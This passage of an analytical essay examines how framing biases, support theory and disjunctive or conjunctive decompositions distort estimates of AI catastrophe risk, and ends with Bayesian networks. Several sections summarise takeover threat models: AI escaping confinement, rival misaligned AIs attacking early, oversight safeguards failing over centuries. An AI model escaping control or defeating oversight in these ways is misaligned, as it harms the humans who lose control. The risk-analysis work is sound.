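| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *What "all other" should have been* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

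If the people who saw the first pruned tree had noticed the missing branches, they would have added the shares of the starting system, the ignition and mischief to "all other problems". That category rose only from 7.8% to 14%, and the rest went to the visible branches. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. Car mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a milder result, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

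A decomposition of AI risk also leaves out branches. Carlsmith deliberately excludes misuse, and he added only a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit his six premises. The car experiment suggests that such allowances tend to be too small, but we can't tell by how much, because nobody knows how likely the missing branches are.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations for the effect. All three could apply to AI. Readers may not think of the missing routes (availability). They may be unsure where a route belongs, and count a terrorist's use of AI under Carlsmith's trillion-dollar failure (ambiguity). Or they may trust that an expert's list would include anything important (credibility).

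In the original paper, *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two, but adding detail within branches had little effect. An analyst who lists "takeover by AI that people built" and "takeover by AI that other AI built" should therefore expect a higher total than one who lists "AI takeover".

Lists can also frighten the people they are meant to reassure. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends burying nuclear waste in a salt bed by going through every way the radioactivity could escape and showing that each is improbable. The audience might come away thinking that more could go wrong than they had realised. An AI company that publishes a list of catastrophes it has guarded against could alarm people in the same way.

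### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler tried to explain these results with a single rule. In *Support Theory* (1994), they propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for the two descriptions. Replacing a description with a list of specific possibilities, which they call unpacking, generally raises its support. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky later found that people gave a higher probability to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to "homicide", although every murderer is one or the other.

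Suppose AI catastrophe has a support of 1 and survival a support of 9. The judged probability of catastrophe is then 1/10, or 10%. If a writer lists several routes to catastrophe and this doubles its support, the probability rises to 2/11, or 18%. If the writer instead lists several ways to survive and this doubles the support for survival, the probability of catastrophe falls to 1/19, or 5%. The estimate changes in both cases without any new evidence about AI. Someone who reads the first list and later the second could give 18% to catastrophe and then 95% to survival, which add up to 113%.

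Doctors make mistakes of this kind. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two other diagnoses. They gave these three diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these cover the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

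In a second study, 52 doctors each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a man with a heart attack: dying in hospital, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living for one to ten years, or living longer. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Probabilities for separate routes to AI catastrophe may be too high in the same way if people judge each route on its own. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. One group of medical students gave the man a 78% chance of surviving his stay in hospital and another gave him a 21% chance of dying there, for a total of 99%. So someone's credences in catastrophe and survival can add up to 100% even if the wording has distorted both.

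The wording can also change decisions. When Redelmeier and colleagues mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis for a woman with a fever and a headache, 20% of students recommended a brain scan. When they also mentioned several more serious conditions, 32% did.

Later experiments have shown that support theory is only roughly right. The formula assumes that the support for one description doesn't depend on what people compare it with, and *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments* reports that this assumption failed when people judged a cyclist's chances in a simulated race. Unpacking can also lower the probability people give. Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease, apparently because the examples were atypical. A list of routes to AI catastrophe might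 therefore lower people's estimates if it starts with the least typical ones.

### The pull towards equal shares

If you know nothing about next week's weather, the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day might seem to be 1 in 7. But if you ask only whether Sunday will be the hottest day or not, it can seem closer to 1 in 2. Fox and Clemen (2005) argue in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided, an effect called partition dependence.

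A simple model of this is a weighted average:

judged probability = w × (the event's share of the list) + (1 − w) × (what the person really believes)

Here w is the strength of the pull. With w = 0.1, a person who believes catastrophe has a 5% chance will say 9.5% if the list is "catastrophe, survival", 7% if it has one kind of catastrophe and three kinds of survival, and 12% if it has three kinds of catastrophe and one of survival. Christiano's 46% is the sum of three bad categories against one good one. If he had worked from that list with the same pull, his real belief would be about 43%.

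This model might also apply to a chain of premises. Each premise is a yes-or-no question, so the pull is towards 50%. That lowers any answer above 50%, as Soares feared, but raises any answer below it. The strongest pull that could have produced Kokotajlo's 98% for premise 6 is w = 0.04. Undoing a pull of that size in all six of Kokotajlo's answers raises their product from 44% to 48%. Undoing it in the superforecasters' answers lowers their product from 0.21% to 0.13%, mainly because they gave premise 5 only 5%. When asked about all six premises directly, the superforecasters gave a number higher than this product. A pull towards 50% can't explain that gap, because it would have made their product too high.

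A large replication found partition dependence again, but the effects were mostly weaker. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (2025), Ding and Feldman repeated four studies from 2003 with 603 Americans. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025), a summary for Peer Community in Registered Reports, which peer-reviewed the work, reports that one effect matched the original, seven were smaller but in the same direction, and two were indistinguishable from zero. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same dependence when people gave ranges, in both the lower and upper limits. Low and high values for each premise, like the ones Carlsmith used to get his range of 1% to 40%, may therefore both be affected.

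### What happens with questions about AI

Surveys on AI have tested some of these effects. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group of AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It asked another group how likely it was that people's inability to control future AI systems would cause the same thing. The second question covers fewer possibilities, since it excludes, for example, a dictator with obedient AI, but its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. This looks like the forecasters' mistake about Poland, in which naming a cause made the outcome seem more likely. The effect may be smaller than the medians suggest, because people tend to give round numbers and the averages were closer, at about 16% for the first question and 19% for the second.

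The Forecasting Research Institute found a far bigger effect from changing the answer format in a survey of the public that accompanied its 2022 tournament. When people gave percentages, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of very rare events such as lightning strikes beside the question, it was about 1 in 30 million. The answers differ by a factor of 600,000, far more than splitting premises is likely to produce. I wouldn't trust either number, because people who answer in percentages seldom go below 1%, and people who have just read about very rare events may think they should give a similar probability.

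There is much less evidence on splitting the AI argument into steps. The superforecasters' direct estimate was about five times the product of their estimates for the premises, but the same people gave both answers after studying the same report. To isolate the effect of splitting, researchers would have to randomly assign people to judge the overall claim, the six premises or a list of ways to survive. So far, studies of judgments about cars and illnesses provide most of the evidence that listing routes to catastrophe raises estimates of AI risk and listing ways to survive lowers them.

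### Ways to get a steadier answer

One remedy is to ask for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people committed the conjunction fallacy when asked how many of 100 men in a health survey had had a heart attack, instead of what percentage. Tversky and Koehler likewise report that the sum of separately judged parts exceeds the estimate for the whole by less when people estimate frequencies. A forecaster could ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures AI causes a catastrophe, and in how many of those it first does a trillion dollars of damage. This makes it obvious that the second number can't be larger than the first. But the health survey concerned real men who could be counted, and imagining futures may not help as much.

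Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at the same level of detail, and especially to unpack the alternatives to the diagnosis they have in mind. They didn't test this advice. For AI, it means setting out ways to survive as carefully as ways to fail. In the support theory example, doubling the support on both sides brings the probability back to 2/20, or 10%. But equal detail doesn't guarantee an equal increase in support. Four vivid disasters may add more support to one side than four committee procedures add to the other.

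In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), Clemen and Ulu propose a more technical fix for quantities such as dates. Their model, like the one above, combines support with a pull towards equal shares, and subtracting one answer from another can cancel the pull. With w = 0.1, someone who believes an AI takeover has a 5% chance of happening by 2040 and a 10% chance by 2070 would report 9.5% and 14%. Both answers are too high, but they differ by 4.5 points, close to the 5 points between the person's actual beliefs.

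Forecasters can also estimate the whole before the parts. In their interviews, McCaslin and colleagues asked each person for an overall probability of extinction from AI before discussing which events would change it. This order stops the list of parts from influencing the first answer, but people may then choose the parts to fit the total they have already given. Ding and Feldman looked at the order of tasks in their replication, but a reviewer called that analysis inconclusive.

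When forecasters get different answers by estimating the risk directly and by multiplying the premises, checking which premise would have to change to make the answers agree is more useful than averaging them. An average could hide a mistake in each. For the superforecasters, raising premise 5 from 5% to 24% would raise the product from 0.21% to 1%, their direct estimate. A forecaster who finds 24% absurd therefore has a reason to doubt the 1%.

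## Is catastrophe the default outcome?

Many people who worry about AI see disaster as the normal course of events and survival as the outcome that needs explaining. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, writes that "destroying the world is the default". Sceptics tend to assume that life will go on unless something unusual stops it.

### What "default" can mean

In these arguments, the "default" outcome can mean what happens if nobody acts to prevent it, what is most likely to happen, or what we should assume will happen until somebody gives us a good reason not to. An outcome can be the default in one of these senses but not in another. A pan of burning oil will burn down the kitchen if nobody does anything, but most pan fires don't destroy kitchens because the cook usually puts a lid on the pan. Similarly, a court presumes a defendant innocent even if most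 defendants are guilty.

Getting from "if nobody acts" to "most likely" requires a premise about what people will do. Suppose catastrophe has an 80% chance if people make no serious effort to prevent it and a 5% chance if they do, and there is a 90% chance that they will. The overall probability is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125

A catastrophe would probably happen if nobody tried to prevent it, but it is still unlikely overall. Christiano similarly estimates a 15% chance that humans build AI systems that take over, which would rise to about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it.

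"Nobody acts" is also unclear for AI, since nobody would build AI if people did nothing. The phrase has to mean that companies keep developing AI but make no special effort at safety, and writers disagree about which efforts count as special. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 70% chance that companies would make their systems safe enough through the training they would do anyway. Harms discusses that step under the heading "Alignment by Default", so each side uses "default" for the outcome it expects.

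The third sense is about the burden of proof. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that debates about AI usually start by assuming that humanity will survive, whereas *AI Survival Stories* starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy us. Cappelen and colleagues say their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising other people's arguments.

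Deciding who bears the burden of proof doesn't show how likely catastrophe is. A sceptic might fail to describe a convincing way to survive because there isn't one, or because the future is hard to predict. The best reason for putting the burden on one side is usually how much harm a mistake would do. Regulators make drug companies show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and they would do so even if most new drugs were harmless. Similarly, someone could think that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe while putting the chance of catastrophe at only 5%.

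### Many routes to disaster

One argument that catastrophe is the most likely outcome is that there are so many ways it could happen. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2018 book chapter, Sotala argues that AI could go wrong in many ways, any one of which could lead to disaster. Most discussions concentrate on one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala warns that concentrating on this story may lead people to overlook the alternatives, and that critics can fairly object that such a specific story is unlikely. The chapter therefore lists several possibilities for each part of the story.

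| Part of the story | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| How strong the AI's position is | Strong enough to dominate the world, or only strong enough to cause a global disaster with at least ten million deaths |
| How AI becomes so capable | One system improves rapidly; many systems improve together; a system becomes very good at something dangerous, such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulation; people gradually hand over power |
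| How it becomes free to act | It escapes; its makers release it for profit, for criminal or ethical reasons, out of desperation, or because they think it is safe; it stays confined but people always follow its advice |
| How many AIs there are | One or several |

Some of these possibilities remove steps that sceptics find implausible. An AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe if it is good enough at designing viruses. It doesn't have to break out of a company's computers if its advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. If several AIs are competing, one with a slim chance of success might act rather than wait, because a rival could act first.

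That last possibility adds a route to disaster but may remove a route to extinction. In one of Sotala's example scenarios, several desperate AIs attack too soon and do terrible damage before people contain them. Sotala deliberately includes disasters of this size, arguing that they could weaken institutions and so make a worse failure more likely. But they are not existential catastrophes in themselves, so a long list of routes to disaster doesn't show that there are many routes to permanently losing humanity's future.

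The list also has more "and" in it than the title suggests. The possibilities within most rows are alternatives, but a complete story needs an entry from every row, and it also needs an AI whose aims conflict with ours. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the relevant AIs have such aims. Given that, suppose there are four independent ways for them to become capable enough, each with a 20% chance, and three independent ways to become free to act, each with a 30% chance. The probability that at least one of the four happens is 59%, and for the three it is 66%. The total is then

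0.3 × 0.59 × 0.66 ≈ 0.12

Adding more ways for an AI to become capable or free cannot raise the total above 30%, because they all depend on the same condition. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a disjunctive argument of this limited kind. It claims that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because it would have many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and each would be enough on its own. That is a good reason to give one premise a high probability, but it is not evidence about the AI's aims.

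### How the routes combine

If several routes are independent, the probability that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)...

Each bracket is the probability that one route doesn't happen, so their product is the probability that none does. Suppose a takeover by misaligned AI has a 10% chance, a permanent dictatorship using obedient AI has a 5% chance, and a gradual loss of human control has an 8% chance. The probability of at least one is

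1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.92 ≈ 0.213

or 21.3%. If the routes are not independent, the answer could be as low as 10%, when the two less likely routes happen only in futures where AI takes over anyway. It could be as high as 23%, when no two routes ever happen together and we can simply add them.

Routes often overlap because they have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is careless about AI, in which case the three routes have a 19%, 9% and 15% chance, and that each has a 1% chance if the world is careful. The averages are still 10%, 5% and 8%, but the total is 20.2%. That is hardly lower than before, because unlikely routes seldom happen together even when they are linked. Overlap matters much more in long lists. The 64% chance from twenty independent 5% routes falls to 44% if each route has a 10% chance in a careless world and none in a careful one.

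*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) acknowledges that the routes can overlap. For example, an AI that gradually acquired a lot of power could later find a way to make itself far more powerful. The post on the reverse multiple-stage fallacy notes that probabilities can be added only if the events exclude one another. Otherwise, twelve routes at 10% each would give a 120% chance that at least one happens. Its author has seldom seen anyone add the numbers explicitly. More often, people say that the case for something is disjunctive and leave readers to overestimate its probability.

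Routes can also be connected in the opposite way. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that precautions against one disaster may make another more likely. Letting only governments and trusted companies use the most powerful models would make them harder for terrorists to misuse, but would also concentrate power. Suppose strict control means a 2% chance of catastrophic misuse and a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship, and open access reverses these numbers. If the two risks are independent, either policy gives an 11.8% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 4% if both risks could be kept to 2%.

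Harms's example of a mistaken forecast also combines a long list of routes to catastrophe, one for each year, so that a 1% risk every year adds up to 63% over a century. The arithmetic is correct if the risk is 1% in every year, given survival up to then, but each safe year is a reason to lower the estimate. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be safe, with no yearly risk, or dangerous, with a yearly risk of 2%. The risk in 2026 is 1%. Anyone still alive at the start of 2093 has good evidence that AI is safe, and should put that year's risk at about 0.4%. The risk over the whole century is 43%, and it can't exceed 50% over any longer period.

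### Does survival need everything to go right?

Soares wants forecasters to compare Carlsmith's list with a list of what survival requires, and gives an example in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. To make it to 2070 alive, he suggests, humanity needs all three of these:

1. At least 20 years to prepare (50%).
2. An alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy (75%).
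3. A research culture that takes alignment seriously and deals with it competently (60%).

Multiplying the probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says the numbers aren't his own and only illustrate the style of argument.

Carlsmith found this helpful, but replied that the argument depends mostly on whether humanity needs all three conditions, and that the probability of this "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". Humanity might survive with less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. So 22.5% is an upper bound on the probability of survival if all three conditions are necessary, and a lower bound if meeting all three is sufficient. If they are neither necessary nor sufficient, it is not a bound.

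To get an actual estimate, we need the chance of survival if some of the conditions fail. The example below treats the three conditions as independent, and the figures in its third column are invented.

| Conditions met | Probability | Survival, if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 22.5% | 100% | 22.5% |
| Two | 45% | 60% | 27% |
| One | 27.5% | 20% | 5.5% |
| None | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
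| Total | 100% | | 55.5% |

Survival is now more likely than not, and most of that probability comes from futures in which at least one listed condition is not met. Someone who thinks each condition is essential would put zeros in the last three rows and get 22.5%. They would have to believe, for example, that a competent research community facing an easy problem would fail if it had only 15 years. That is a strong claim, and calling survival conjunctive does not establish it.

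This also suggests how to reconcile the two lists. Someone could accept Carlsmith's probabilities for all his premises and also think that Soares's three conditions had a 22.5% chance of holding together and were enough for survival. They would then have to put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 between 5% and 77.5%. Where it falls in that range depends on futures that neither list describes.

Soares's 2022 post makes the case for his own view, that misaligned AI has a more than 90% chance of ruining the world in our lifetimes. It gives a longer list of requirements in three groups:

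- *The state of the world.* There has to be a way to use early AI to prevent later AI from destroying the world, and a leading organisation has to know about it and have time to carry it out. That probably means either that one organisation is several years ahead or that all the leading ones are cautious and friendly. Governments must not get in the way.
- *Technical alignment.* Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work without an actual AGI to study.
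- *The organisation itself.* Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and the team must neither split up nor leak the technology.

He grants that these can make up for one another, so a good enough technical solution might work even in a badly run organisation. He also anticipates the objection that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He says the requirements are correlated, mainly because a competent civilisation would meet most of them and an incompetent one would fail most. However long he makes the list, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

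An invented example shows how much the correlation between requirements matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent and meets every requirement, and a 90% chance that it is incompetent and has a 20% chance of meeting each one independently. Each requirement then has a 28% chance of being met overall. Treating the requirements as independent and multiplying gives a 2.2% chance of survival with three requirements and 0.05% with six. The correct chance is 10.7% with three and about 10% with six.

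The list therefore adds very little to Soares's conclusion, which depends almost entirely on his view of human competence. Someone who used the same list but thought there was a 50% chance of a competent response would put the chance of survival at 50% or more. His main evidence is the response to Covid-19, when the US federal government banned private tests and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. That is worrying, but the same government helped pay for vaccines that reached the public within a year.

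A commenter called titotal found that Soares's post was missing a premise, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Without it, failing to meet the requirements would lead to a dangerous AI but not necessarily to ruin. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed only about 72 hours of self-play to surpass what people had learned about Go in 2,500 years. He called this a strong hint, not a proof. The example is weaker evidence about conflict with humans than about Go, because an AI can't fight millions of practice wars in an exact simulation of the world.

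### Avoiding catastrophe and reaching safety

Lifland made a related objection in reviewing Carlsmith's report. Players of strategy board games often think in terms of "win conditions", positions from which they would be confident of winning. Lifland thinks we should likewise ask how likely humanity is to reach a position where new dangerous AI is extremely unlikely to appear. For example, the leading developers might agree to slow down and use safe AI to detect dangerous systems.

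Carlsmith's premises instead lead the reader to imagine particular systems and ask whether they would disempower everyone. Lifland worries that readers then forget how many developers there will be. If it is hard to stop every new developer from building a dangerous system, the later premises may deserve very high probabilities, even though such probabilities sound overconfident.

Carlsmith answered that the probability of reaching an ideal future covers too much, including misuse, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that this would make the project harder, but said that a state can be stable enough to prevent catastrophe without being ideal.

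Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, objected more bluntly that the failure of one of Carlsmith's premises doesn't produce a good outcome. If there are no strong incentives to build APS systems, somebody might still build them because they want to. If alignment is easy, careful companies might still lose to competitors that skip it, a dictator might use obedient AI to hold power forever, or people might permanently build today's moral mistakes into the systems.

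We can estimate roughly how much these omitted routes would add. By Carlsmith's numbers, there is a 35% chance that APS systems are not feasible by 2070, which would delay the danger rather than remove it. If the systems were certain to arrive later and his other figures stayed the same, this would add 2.8 percentage points to his 5.1%. There is also a 31% chance that APS systems are feasible and attractive but not much harder to build safely. If 10% of those futures ended in one of Larsen's disasters, that would add another 3.1 points.

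The total would be about 11%, more than double the original figure but still far too low to make catastrophe the most likely outcome. To conclude that it is, someone would have to argue that catastrophe is likely even when Carlsmith's premises fail.

The future could also be disappointing, unjust or ordinary without being a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A good outcome may well require many things to go right, but it doesn't follow that avoiding catastrophe does. Soares's 2022 list has this problem too, because he asks what has to happen for people to use AI "to make things good".

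### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues offer the most complete list of ways humanity could survive. They start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful systems will destroy humanity. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people no longer make meaningful choices. A world in which AI holds political power but leaves people free to run their private lives doesn't count as destruction. They consider a period of a few thousand years.

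Each premise can fail in two ways. AI might never become extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). Or it might become extremely powerful without destroying us, either because its goals give it no reason to do so (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable any system that tries (oversight).

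A technical plateau may not prevent catastrophe, because AI could help design better AI, and millions of systems no smarter than people might be dangerous enough. Cappelen and colleagues accept that developers may run out of training data or need new designs, but think such obstacles are more likely to delay AI for decades than for millennia.

*Cultural plateau.* A ban would need a shared belief that AI is dangerous and cooperation among competitors who each gain by cheating. The most promising trigger is an accident, but small accidents are easily ignored, and accidents large enough to shock people into a ban are less likely. The accident would also have to be clearly the AI's fault and not look fixable with a small engineering change. None of the cited cases of learning from accidents has held back a technology for anything like a thousand years.

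*Alignment.* Humanity doesn't need AI to be morally perfect, only uninterested in destroying us. But companies want AI workers that help them beat other companies, so the systems will have goals that conflict with some people's. They may also compete with people for resources and resist human control. If a system were so indifferent to us that it left Earth, the labs would build another that stayed.

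Every safeguard for overseeing AI systems depends on something fallible, such as a person watching a screen or a switch that has to work. Small risks of failure add up over thousands of years, and safety techniques will sometimes lag behind new abilities. If the systems did become perfectly safe, developers would use that safety to make them more powerful.

The challenge to oversight has the same form as Harms's example of yearly risk. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 86% over 2,000 years. If the risk is instead equally likely to be zero every year or 0.2% every year, the average is still 0.1%, but the total falls to 49%. Cappelen and colleagues note that risks accumulate only if they are not perfectly correlated, but don't estimate how correlated they are.

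To calculate the chance of destruction, they multiply the probabilities that each way of surviving fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. Their examples, with the chance of success at each stage, include:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
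|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| *Humanity is destroyed* | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist who gives each stage a 5% to 25% chance of preventing destruction. It reports a 24% to 81% probability of destruction, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴). The pessimist's probability of destruction in the table is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, which is only about three times as high for the optimist as for the pessimist.

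Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, at least 5%, and that anyone who denies this must be unreasonably confident about the ways to survive. But a 53% chance of success at each stage already brings the risk down to 5%, and a 68% chance brings it down to 1%. Neither figure seems to require much confidence, so the case for a significant risk has to rest on the specific challenges to survival. Most of those challenges are much stronger over thousands of years than over the next fifty, so the 5% isn't comparable with Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by 2070.

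Dung objected that the list of ways to survive is incomplete, so the calculation gives only an upper bound on the risk. One missing possibility is a world with many superhuman AIs in which the aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth way to survive, but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, since the friend might have some other reason but probably doesn't.

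The comparison works because people have been to many parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive powerful AI or fail to. The list of four ways to survive may therefore be incomplete, and in the experiment with cars that wouldn't start, even experienced mechanics underestimated how much was missing from a diagram of possible causes. A fifth way to survive, with a 30% chance of success given that the other four have failed, would lower the moderate optimist's probability of catastrophe from 6.25% to 4.4%, below the 5% that Cappelen and colleagues call significant.

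Improving one safeguard can also reduce the chance that another succeeds. In one scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there was no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system defeats the technology and destroys humanity. Somebody who raises the probability that oversight works may therefore need to lower the probability of a ban. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that some safety work should prepare to use accidents to secure bans, though they say clearly that nobody should cause accidents.

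### One set of probabilities, four descriptions

The EA Forum page on conjunctive and disjunctive models gives an example that combines the two, a disaster that happens if conditions C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 holds. Let C1 be that someone builds powerful misaligned AI, C2 that society could not stop such an AI, and C3 that someone uses obedient AI to set up a permanent dictatorship. This table gives an invented probability for every combination of the three conditions.

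| C1: misaligned AI | C2: society can't stop it | C3: dictatorship | Probability | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2% | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 8% | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2% | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 28% | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1% | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | 9% | No |
| No | No | Yes | 2% | Yes |
| No | No | No | 48% | No |

Catastrophe has a total probability of 15% and survival 85%. We can describe these same eight rows in four ways:

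- *Catastrophe has two routes.* It happens through an unstoppable misaligned AI (10%) or a dictatorship (7%). Both happen in 2% of futures, so the total is 10 + 7 − 2 = 15%.
- *Catastrophe has two requirements.* There must be a misaligned AI or a dictatorship (43%), and then society must be unable to stop a misaligned AI or there must be a dictatorship (35%, given the first requirement). The product is 15%.
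- *Survival has two requirements.* There must be no dictatorship (93%), and then there must be no misaligned AI or society must be able to stop it (91%, given no dictatorship). The product is 85%.
- *Survival has two routes.* Either there is no dictatorship and no misaligned AI (57%), or there is no dictatorship and society could stop a misaligned AI (76%). Both are true in 48% of futures, so the total is 57 + 76 − 48 = 85%.

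A writer can make catastrophe sound like the default by choosing the description with two routes to it or the one with two requirements for survival, and can make it sound far-fetched by choosing either of the others. The choice doesn't change any number in the table, so hearing that AI risk is "disjunctive" should not by itself change anyone's credence.

Calling an outcome conjunctive can still be useful shorthand for saying that its requirements are individually unlikely and mostly unconnected, as in Carlsmith's example of a lottery win, a shark and a bolt of lightning. But that claim needs its own evidence. Evidence about the conditions can change the probability of catastrophe a great deal. For example, if we learned that society could not stop a misaligned AI, only four of the eight rows would remain possible, and the probability would rise from 15% to 55%.

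## Can a network of causes replace a chain of premises?

A table with eight rows can list every combination of three yes-or-no conditions, such as misaligned AI, a society that can't stop it and a dictatorship, and give each combination a probability. The table captures every correlation between the conditions and every route to catastrophe. But it doubles in length with each new condition, so twenty conditions need more than a million rows. A Bayesian network produces the same table from far fewer numbers, as long as each condition directly depends on only a few of the others.

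### How a Bayesian network works

A network has three parts:

- **Nodes.** Each node is a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether takeoff is fast or slow.
- **Arrows.** An arrow runs from one node to another that it directly affects. The nodes with arrows into a node are its parents. The arrows must never form a loop.
- **Tables.** Each node has a table with the probability of its answers for every combination of its parents' answers. A node without parents has a single set of probabilities.

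To find the probability of any complete combination of answers, we take the matching entry from each table and multiply them:

P(X₁, X₂, ..., Xₙ) = P(X₁ given its parents) × P(X₂ given its parents) × ... × P(Xₙ given its parents)

The network simplifies the chain rule by making each claim conditional only on its parents instead of on all the earlier claims. Leaving out an arrow therefore means assuming that, once we know a claim's parents, the other earlier claims give no further information about whether it is true.

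### A four-node example

Suppose takeoff speed affects both alignment and society's response, because a fast takeoff leaves less time for research and for politics. Whether there is a catastrophe depends on how those two turn out. Here are some invented tables:

| Node | Parents | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast | None | 40% |
| Alignment is too hard to solve in time | Takeoff | 80% if fast, 30% if slow |
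| Society's response fails | Takeoff | 90% if fast, 40% if slow |
| Catastrophe | Alignment, response | 60% if alignment is too hard and the response fails, 5% if only one of these happens, 1% if neither does |

The probability that alignment is too hard and the response fails is 36%, the sum of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 for a fast takeoff and 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 for a slow one. The other combinations are calculated the same way.

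| Alignment | Response | Probability | Catastrophe, if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too hard | Fails | 36% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Too hard | Works | 14% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Solved | Fails | 24% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Solved | Works | 26% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Total | | 100% | | 23.8% |

Someone who ignored takeoff speed would give alignment a 50% chance of being too hard, the response a 60% chance of failing, and catastrophe a 60% chance if both happen. Multiplying these gives 18%. But if alignment is too hard, the response is 72% likely to fail, because a fast takeoff is then more likely. With that conditional probability, the chain gives 0.5 × 0.72 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The remaining 2.2 points come from the other three rows, which the chain leaves out.

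The careful chain's estimate is only slightly too low, so the network's main advantage here is that its questions are easier. People estimate how society would cope with a fast takeoff and with a slow one, instead of imagining a world where alignment has failed and working out what that implies about politics. They can then calculate the update, which Yudkowsky thinks people do badly in their heads. The advantage would be larger with more linked premises, as when six premises all depend on whether the world is fragile or sturdy.

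The network also shows how evidence about one variable should change the probabilities of the others. If we learn that takeoff will be slow, the risk falls to 9.9%. If we learn instead that alignment is too hard, the probability of a fast takeoff rises from 40% to 64%.

Omitting the arrow between alignment and the response might be a mistake, though, because hard alignment problems could cause accidents that alarm people into acting. If the response to a slow takeoff failed only 20% of the time when alignment was too hard, the total would fall to 21.8%.

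### Counting the numbers

A yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' answers.

| Parents | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
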